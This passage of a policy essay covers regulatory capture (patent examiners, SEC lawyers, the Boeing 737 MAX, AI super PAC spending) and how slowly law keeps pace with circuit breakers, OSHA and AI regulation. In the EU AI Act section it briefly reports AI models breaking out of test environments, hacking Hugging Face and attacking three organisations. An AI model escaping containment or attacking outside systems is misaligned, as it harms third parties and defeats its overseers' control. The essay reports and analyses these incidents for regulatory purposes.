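American policy on leaded petrol went wrong for half a century, partly because the industry controlled the research. That case shows how bad industry influence can get, but not how common it is, because historians mostly write about the episodes that ended badly. To estimate how often capture defeats regulation, a researcher would need a set of decisions chosen without regard to how they turned out. She would then have to apply Carpenter and Moss's test to each one, by checking whether the industry's influence shifted the decision away from the public interest.

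The hardest part of measuring capture is finding out what an official would have decided without the industry's influence. Suppose an agency approves 80 per cent of applications from firms that hire its former staff, and 65 per cent of all others. The gap may be due to favouritism, or those firms may submit better applications. A researcher can distinguish the two if the agency assigns applications to officials at random, or if she can compare how the same official treats both kinds of firm. Few agencies allow either comparison, and those that do aren't the ones people worry about most.

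### Officials who leave for the industry

The best measurements concern the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between government and the businesses they deal with. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether inventions deserve patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. The office is unusually easy to study because it assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so an examiner can't pick the easy ones from a firm she likes.

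Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million of these decisions to the examiners' later careers. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to that firm than to others. The gap is still 8.5 percentage points after allowing for how generous each examiner was overall and how well each firm did with other examiners.

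Perhaps an examiner admires a firm's work, grants it more patents for that reason and then applies for a job there. Several further results make this unlikely to be the whole story:

- The same examiners were also generous to other firms in the postcode where they ended up working.
- They favoured firms near their old universities, where graduates often want to live. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.
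- The favour was larger in years when firms were hiring.
- The resulting patents were worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often, and citations are a common proxy for quality.

This is about as strong as evidence of capture gets, and it allows a rough estimate of scale. Only 7 per cent of the applications went to examiners who later joined a firm. Even if all of those had come from the examiner's future employer, and favouritism had raised each one's chance of being granted by 12 percentage points, the office's overall grant rate would have risen by less than one point. That looks like weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

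Enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave in the opposite way. In *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases filed between 1990 and 2007 over false accounts. Nearly a third of the lawyers left for private law firms. If they had been trying to win goodwill from future employers, their cases should have had more lenient outcomes than their colleagues’ cases.

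deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later left the agency won larger damages than other SEC lawyers in cases that involved damages. They were no less likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to charge the chief executive personally. Those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC were the toughest. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of firm specialisation was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7 per cent more likely. This fits Yandle's point that ambition can encourage enforcement.

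On some measures, though, enforcement was weaker when lawyers bound for specialist firms were based in Washington, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also starts only once the SEC has filed a case, so it would miss a favour done by never bringing one, and the SEC doesn't publish data on people it investigated and let go. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before any litigation. To address this gap, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped. They found no sign of leniency there either, but the test is indirect.

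One plausible reason that patent examiners go easy and SEC lawyers get tough is that the lawyers' work is more visible to the public. An examiner decides more or less alone, and her supervisor usually approves the decision with little scrutiny. Her name is on the cover sheet that the law firm receives, so the firm knows who helped it, but hardly anyone else is looking. An SEC lawyer's results are public, and a weak settlement would make the lawyer look unskilled. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise describes findings that differ from agency to agency. Tabakovic and Wollmann add that earlier studies of bank examiners mostly found no capture. They also mention that analysts at private credit rating agencies gave slightly higher ratings to companies that later hired them, so replacing public regulators with private ones would not eliminate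 the revolving door.

Lobbyists are a different case, because they sell access to officials after leaving government. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimated what that access is worth by comparing two groups of former congressional staff who had become lobbyists: those whose old boss had left Congress and those whose old boss, in the same party and chamber, had stayed. When a senator left, the revenue that former staff brought in fell by 24 per cent, or about 182,000 dollars a year for a typical lobbyist.

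Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a senator leaves office, lobbyists who used to work for that senator suffer an immediate and lasting drop in revenue. The drop was large for former staff of senators on the committees that control taxes and spending, and statistically undetectable for former staff of members with no seat on such committees. Expertise can't explain it, because the lobbyists know as much about lawmaking after the senator leaves as before. Clients are clearly paying for the connection. But the study doesn't show that any senator voted differently. Clients might be paying for meetings that change nothing, though so many companies are unlikely to keep making that mistake.

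Companies' hiring is ambiguous in the same way. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that firms appoint 10 to 29 per cent more former regulators after the rules governing those firms tighten substantially. The firms may want influence over the rules or someone who can explain how to comply.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Patent examiners make thousands of small decisions, and a few bad ones do limited damage. The Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs in the United States, makes very few decisions as big as approving the Boeing 737 MAX, and its failure in that case contributed to 346 deaths.

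In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its best-selling airliner with larger engines to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The engines had to sit further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people respectively.

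The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of an aircraft, and for decades it has let company engineers do some of the checking. Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed these engineers and they dealt directly with its staff. Under a scheme Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

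MCAS was originally designed to work only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and up to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had a large financial stake in the training decision, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of 1 million dollars a plane if pilots needed time in a simulator.

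A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the FAA.

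Missing information doesn't fully explain the regulator's failure, though. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA had reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

This was partly fraud rather than capture. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But the deception worked because the FAA had given up most of its own means of checking. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on how well the MAX's rudder cables needed protecting from engine debris, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of capture.

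Nobody knows what the FAA would have caught if it had kept the certification work on the 737 MAX that it delegated to Boeing, since it was short of engineers who understood the software. Regulators in other countries, who had less reason to please Boeing, also approved the MAX, although they relied heavily on the FAA's judgement. American airlines had hardly any passenger deaths in the decade when delegation was expanding. The MAX shows how delegation can fail, but anyone arguing that it usually fails would have to explain that record.

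The United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it is triggered and can't overpower the pilots. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose how such systems work, gave the FAA a say in choosing the company employees who act on its behalf, and banned managers from interfering with those employees. The FAA also resumed issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX itself.

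Then in January 2024 a fuselage panel blew off an almost new MAX in mid-air, because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. This was a manufacturing fault, so it doesn't show that the reforms of design approval had failed. But a few weeks later, experts appointed under the 2020 law reported that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could still face retaliation. The FAA capped MAX production after the accident, but by autumn 2025 it had raised the cap and let Boeing issue some of the safety certificates again.

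### What reaches the officials who write AI policy

Frontier AI developers have the same advantage over officials that Boeing had, since they know their own products best. But nothing like the patent data exists for AI policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) is an early interview study of what insiders expected. Nearly all of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, 13 named advocacy such as lobbying, and nine named control over the information that officials receive. Seven named the companies' prestige, and seven named their influence on the media. These counts probably understate the importance of less visible channels.

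The worry about information is partly testable. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described "information capture", in which well-funded participants submit so much technical material that they gain control of the outcome. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, their submissions should contain more evidence than other commenters'.

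In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources they cited. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources, civil society groups about nine and universities nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did.

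Tran and colleagues had also expected companies to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Most self-citation (55 per cent) came from 38 of the 779 commenters. These were organisations of several kinds, including 13 civil society groups.

This is evidence against one version of the worry, but counting citations misses the kind of information that mattered most with the MAX. A developer can tell an agency that its own tests found no danger without citing anything, and the agency may have no way to check. The count also doesn't show what officials did with the evidence, and many of these proposals don't have a final rule yet.

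Older research on other subjects provides more evidence about the effect, but the findings are mixed. According to Tran and colleagues, several studies by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-funded groups only to reject them, apparently so that the rule would stand up in court.

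### AI money in the 2026 elections

Companies can also try to influence lawmakers. Two rival networks of *super PACs* spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 American midterm elections. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a network that started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has a stake in OpenAI. The network had raised more than 140 million dollars by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

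Public First supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to Public First, as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to a tally reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter went on one Democratic primary in New York City in June, in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Stan puts Public First's spending in his favour at about $15 million, while Fortune (2026) puts the total from all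 groups that favour AI safety at $19 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, even though the network backing Bores had spent about twice as much as the network opposing him. Lasher won 39 per cent of the vote and had no large AI donor behind him. He then promised to pursue the same AI policies as Bores, so the network that defeated Bores still faced an opponent with the same views.

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest amount spent on such a race was 4.8 million dollars, from Leading the Future's super PACs, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races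 also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links the results partly to voters' anger about data centres. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The industry lost at the polls, but neither a loss nor a win would show whether it had tried to capture Congress or had succeeded in doing so.

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. But a committee that supports only candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning will win about 95 per cent of its races even if its money has no effect. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much backing favourites raised the win rate of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was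 already the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

A super PAC can change policy even when it loses elections. The Argument describes Fairshake's method as a threat. Candidates who opposed cryptocurrency could expect expensive advertising against them, and after Fairshake helped to defeat a few in 2024, others probably became reluctant to propose rules. If the threat works, the evidence is that some bills are never introduced. But threats can also lose force. Sherrod Brown, the most prominent senator to lose in 2024, won a seat again in 2026 despite $64 million of cryptocurrency money against him.

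To show that election spending led to capture, a critic would have to prove that the money changed the result, that the winner voted differently from the person who would otherwise have held the seat, and that the vote harmed the public. The two AI networks disagree about what harms the public. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, treats OpenAI, Anthropic and their backers as parts of one effort to buy influence, although they fund opposite sides. But if opposing regulation and supporting it both count as capture, nothing a company does could be evidence against capture.

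A better test would compare the votes of members of Congress who are about to retire, and so have no campaign to protect, with those of similar colleagues who are running again. If the retiring members supported AI rules more, and the gap had opened after August 2025, that would suggest the threat was working. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because some retiring members are looking for jobs with the companies concerned.

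### Which remedies have a record

Jobs after office are the best-documented channel of capture, because researchers can see individual decisions change at the patent office. Researchers have reliable estimates of what personal connections are worth in money, but no proof of what benefits they bring. Control over information has done the most visible damage, as with leaded petrol and the Boeing 737 MAX, but the evidence is case histories, which can't be used to work out how often this happens. Campaign spending on AI policy is well recorded, but there are almost no records of its effect on any rule.

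The remedies have been studied much less than the problem. A common one is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for businesses they used to regulate. In 2011, Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared American states with and without such laws for the commissioners who regulate electricity and other utilities. Commissioners under these laws were less likely to move to private employers afterwards, but they also served shorter terms and had less expertise, which regulators depend on. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results to justify a ban, because it might keep talented people out of the patent office and because the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

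Laws against bribery don't help much. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can reveal. The revolving door needs no agreement, because an official who wants a job in the industry can see whom the firms have hired in the past. The reforms after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes went further by changing who chooses the engineers who certify aircraft and who may put pressure on them. But such design disasters are so rare that a few years without another can't show that the reforms worked.

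The contrast between patent examiners and SEC lawyers suggests a simpler remedy, making leniency visible. An agency could publish how each official treats each firm, and have a second official decide a random sample of the cases without seeing the first decision. Neither study tested this, but the patent office handles enough cases to find out within a year or two whether it works.

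## Whether law can keep pace, from trading halts to AI

Congress changed the rules for approving aircraft 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash, which is quick for American safety regulation. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by Congress's auditors, measured how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took to issue safety rules, which cover most American workplaces. The 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

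These figures understate the lag. GAO measured from when OSHA publicly began work on a standard, and by then the hazard had often been hurting workers for years. It also counted only the standards that OSHA had finished, so it left out the rule on silica dust, which OSHA began working on in 1997 and didn't issue until 2016.

OSHA spends much of this time gathering evidence that will satisfy a court. It must show that compliance is technically possible and affordable for every affected industry. Its staff visit workplaces to collect this evidence, but generally only where the employer agrees. Designing an industry survey and getting it approved takes at least a year, and consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months.

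The fastest of the 58 standards, which took OSHA 15 months, may help explain why officials are so careful. It set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants in a single rule. An appeals court threw the rule out in 1992 because OSHA hadn't shown that each substance posed a significant risk at the existing limit. Officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards again.

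Some of the delay is a political choice, though. Congress or the courts set time limits for nine of the standards, which took 55 months on average, so the other 49 must have averaged about 100. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of deadlines, since Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA takes 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard.

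OSHA can also issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once and lasts six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of them at least in part. In 1983 it estimated that six months of stricter asbestos limits would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths, but a court found the projection too uncertain. OSHA didn't issue another emergency standard until the Covid pandemic. The Supreme Court blocked its rule requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested about ten weeks after the rule appeared.

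The agency that regulates mines has done much better. GAO reports that it issued five emergency standards from 1987 onwards and that nobody challenged any of them in court. It oversees only one industry, its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, and judges apply a more lenient test to its rules. An agency that already knows the industry can act quickly when something goes wrong, whereas OSHA first has to learn about the industry involved.

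### Rules written in advance

All these delays come before a rule exists. Regulators can apply a rule almost instantly if they have decided in advance what to measure, what reading counts as dangerous and what to do when it is reached. An electrical fuse works like this, and so do the *circuit breakers* on stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall too far. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987.

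On 6 May 2010, at 2.32 pm, an investment firm's computer began to sell 75,000 futures contracts whose value followed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program placed orders at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume was a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. But high-speed traders were buying the contracts and trading them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume. The program therefore sold faster as real buyers were disappearing.

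The Dow Jones index fell to nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic rule at the futures exchange in Chicago paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, which was too short a time for any official to assess the situation and act. When trading resumed, the futures stopped falling and began to recover.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading. It required a fall of 10 per cent, and after 2.30 pm even that would not have stopped trading. Some shares kept falling for several minutes and traded for as little as a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. According to IEX (2020), an American stock exchange, the consensus afterwards was that a market-wide halt would have been better.

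On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the SEC approved the first fix, a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC and the futures regulator did not publish their full explanation of the crash until 1 October (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). The SEC could act before it understood the cause because the exchanges had drafted the rule, it was a temporary trial, and an unnecessary five-minute pause does little harm.

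These pauses began only after somebody had traded at a bad price. From April 2013 the exchanges replaced them with price bands, which prevent such trades. If a large company's share has averaged 100 dollars over the past five minutes, the exchanges' computers will, during most of the day, block any trade below 95 dollars or above 105. If the price stays stuck at one of these limits for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

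The market-wide rule changed at the same time. According to the SEC, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7 or 13 per cent from the previous day's close now stops all trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3.25 pm. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The complete repair therefore took almost three years, even in a field with good data, few exchanges and a regulator that everyone accepted.

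### Whether the halts helped

The new market-wide circuit breaker first tripped in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. No market-wide halt had occurred since October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.34 am | −7% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9.35 am | −7% | −9.5% |
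| 16 | 9.30 am | −7% | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12.56 pm | −7% | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than it had stood at the halt. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because investors had good reason to think companies were worth less than the day before. A halt can only give people time to find out what they are willing to pay, so it should be judged by whether trading was more orderly afterwards.

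The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that, on average, returns stabilised after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchange representatives and industry advisers prepared for the SEC, also concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Both groups were judging their own members' rule. Violent trading also tends to settle down on its own, so calm after a halt doesn't prove that the halt caused it.

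The main theoretical objection is the *magnet effect*. A trader who needs to sell today and sees the market down 6 per cent may sell at once because she fears being trapped by a halt at 7 per cent. If many traders do this, their selling causes the halt. MIT Sloan describes a model by Hui Chen and his co-authors in which a circuit breaker generally lowers prices and makes a fall to the threshold more likely, compared with the same market without one.

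China provides the best real example. In January 2016 its regulators introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it reached the second about a minute after trading resumed. The regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading.

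In America in 2020, by contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The design of the halts may explain the difference. After the first pause, a Chinese investor still holding shares was 2 percentage points from being locked in until the next day, while an American investor was 6 points from another 15-minute halt. The magnet effect therefore seems to come more from badly spaced thresholds than from halts themselves, although four days of halts in America and two in China are very little evidence.

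Price bands have caused trouble too. Their designers had prepared for problems in one share at a time, not in hundreds at once. On 24 August 2015 the bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, and traders struggled to value funds whose component shares had stopped trading.

### The EU's AI Act

Circuit breakers guard against a kind of harm that their authors had already seen. Legislators who regulate AI are dealing with a technology that changes while they write. The European Union started early, and its AI Act has had this history:

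| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and national governments agree on a text |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on eight uses of AI begin |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine those developers |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban begins |
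| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The EU's AI Act took five years and three months to get from the proposal to the power to fine a developer of general-purpose models. That is less time than OSHA needed for an average standard, and the Act covers far more. But the 2021 proposal hardly mentioned general-purpose models, which became the main concern after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so legislators had to add rules for them halfway through. Starting early meant that the EU drafted its rules before it knew which systems would matter most, much as Collingridge's dilemma would predict, but it also gave legislators a draft they could amend.

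The last two dates in the table come from a 2026 amendment called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 and 12 months, largely because European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The EU moved faster on another part of the amendment, the ninth ban listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. Public anger over such images peaked in January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok produced them in large numbers. The ban followed in less than a year, partly because hardly anyone was willing to defend the product.

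The first serious test of the Commission's new powers concerns accidents during the testing of AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The Commission confirms only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies.

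The law may not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

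The exemption makes sense if a model can't hurt anyone before its release. That was a reasonable assumption in 2021, when models mostly wrote text for their users, but it is false now that agents can use the internet. Faster enforcement wouldn't solve this problem. If the lawyers are right, the Act has to be amended, and the Commission will have to start the legislative process again.

### American states and Congress

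California moved much faster than the EU. Its Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025, nine months after a state senator introduced it, and took effect in January 2026. The largest frontier AI developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

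California moved faster because its law requires less. Officials didn't have to define a safe model, because the law lets each company write its own plan and then holds the company to it. The penalty is also small, since a million dollars is 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion.

Congress has been trying to write a national AI law, and most versions would override state laws, which is called *pre-emption*. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft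 would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called these talks the most likely route to a law that year but found the negotiators divided over how far to go. Neither draft has become law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again in the next one.

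Pre-emption can leave a gap in regulation, because a freeze on state laws begins at once but an agency may still have to write the details of the federal rules that replace them. If the agency took as long as OSHA does on average, the three-year freeze would end almost five years before the federal rules were ready. A national law could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

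No frontier AI developer is publicly known to have paid a fine under any of these laws yet. So far, the laws have mainly produced documents: California's required safety plans, developers' reports to officials, and the replies the Commission is now reading. Europe's high-risk duties, New York's law and every federal proposal are not yet in force.

### How far AI moved in the meantime

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data, reports that this length used to double about every 7 months, but closer to every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. It adds that the change could be an artefact of the method.

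| Period | Length | Growth at the older rate | Growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's disclosure to the Commission's questions | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| From the signing of New York's law to its start | 12 months | 3 times | 11 times |
| Postponement of the EU's duties for high-risk uses | 16 months | 5 times | 24 times |

Even the older rate implies growth of about 500 times over the five years and three months from the Commission's proposal to its enforcement powers. When the Commission published the proposal, the best models could do tasks that take a person a few seconds. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

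The pace may have risen again since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guesses that about 80 per cent of this acceleration comes from AI helping with the research. If the pace has doubled, as much change now happens during a one-year delay as used to happen during a two-year delay.

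The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

None of these numbers measures harm. A model that can work for five times as long isn't five times as dangerous, and a rule doesn't become obsolete just because models improve. A duty to report serious accidents within 72 hours will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now. Rules go out of date when they depend on a detail of the technology, as the exemption for research does. Legislators can therefore reduce the damage from their slowness by putting general duties in the law itself and technical details in rules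 that are easier to change.

### Designs for a shorter lag

One way for law to keep pace is to make duties scale with capability, so that stricter rules apply automatically once a model passes a threshold. The EU and California both base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. A developer knows the amount of computation before training begins, and the figure is hard to dispute.

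The computation used to train a model is only a proxy for what the model can do, and the relationship changes as methods improve. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth as many in three years, well below California's threshold. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold by itself, whereas in California a state department reviews the definitions each year but only the legislature can change them.

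A threshold for the ability itself would avoid the drift. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, but it is much less automatic than a circuit breaker.

| | Trading halt | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A public index, updated every second | Test results and research data held by the company |
| Who applies it | The exchanges' computers | The developer |
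| Cost of a false alarm | 15 minutes without trading | Possibly months without a useful model |

Whether an AI company has crossed a threshold is more open to dispute than whether the S&P 500 has fallen by 7 per cent, and Anthropic's case shows how much the answer can depend on who makes the assessment. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version, called it plausible that the overall figure did exceed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the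 company's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, on the basis of what it expected from future models.

Another approach is to *delegate the technical standards* to a body that can revise them without new legislation. The results have been mixed. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges got their first fix approved in only 35 days. In the EU, independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models in under a year and finished it before the duties began. But the standards for high-risk uses came so late that the rules depending on them had to be delayed. In OSHA's first two years, Congress let it adopt existing industry standards without the usual procedures, which gave it a large rulebook almost at once. But four decades later, GAO found that the vast majority of those standards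 had never changed.

Incentives partly explain this. The exchanges wanted to regain investors' trust, so they had reason to hurry. A company facing new duties gains from each month a standard is late if the duties can't start without it. A legislature could reverse that incentive by fixing a start date for the duties and writing a strict default that applies until the standard is ready.

*Embedded evaluators* address the shortage of information. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. Anthropic has since given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has announced agreements with four outside groups. An outsider working from published documents can usually say only that a company hasn't proved its case, as METR (2026)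 did in May about an earlier risk report. With access to the data, METR could estimate the speed-up itself and show that the public version of the August report had understated it.

The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to demand the full report.

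Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, so it is more like the OSHA researcher who can visit only the factories that let her in. METR also can't order anyone to stop. Mine inspectors have a legal right of entry and belong to an agency that can write emergency rules. With that combination, the agency has issued rules quickly, and courts have not overturned them so far.

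## What regulation costs

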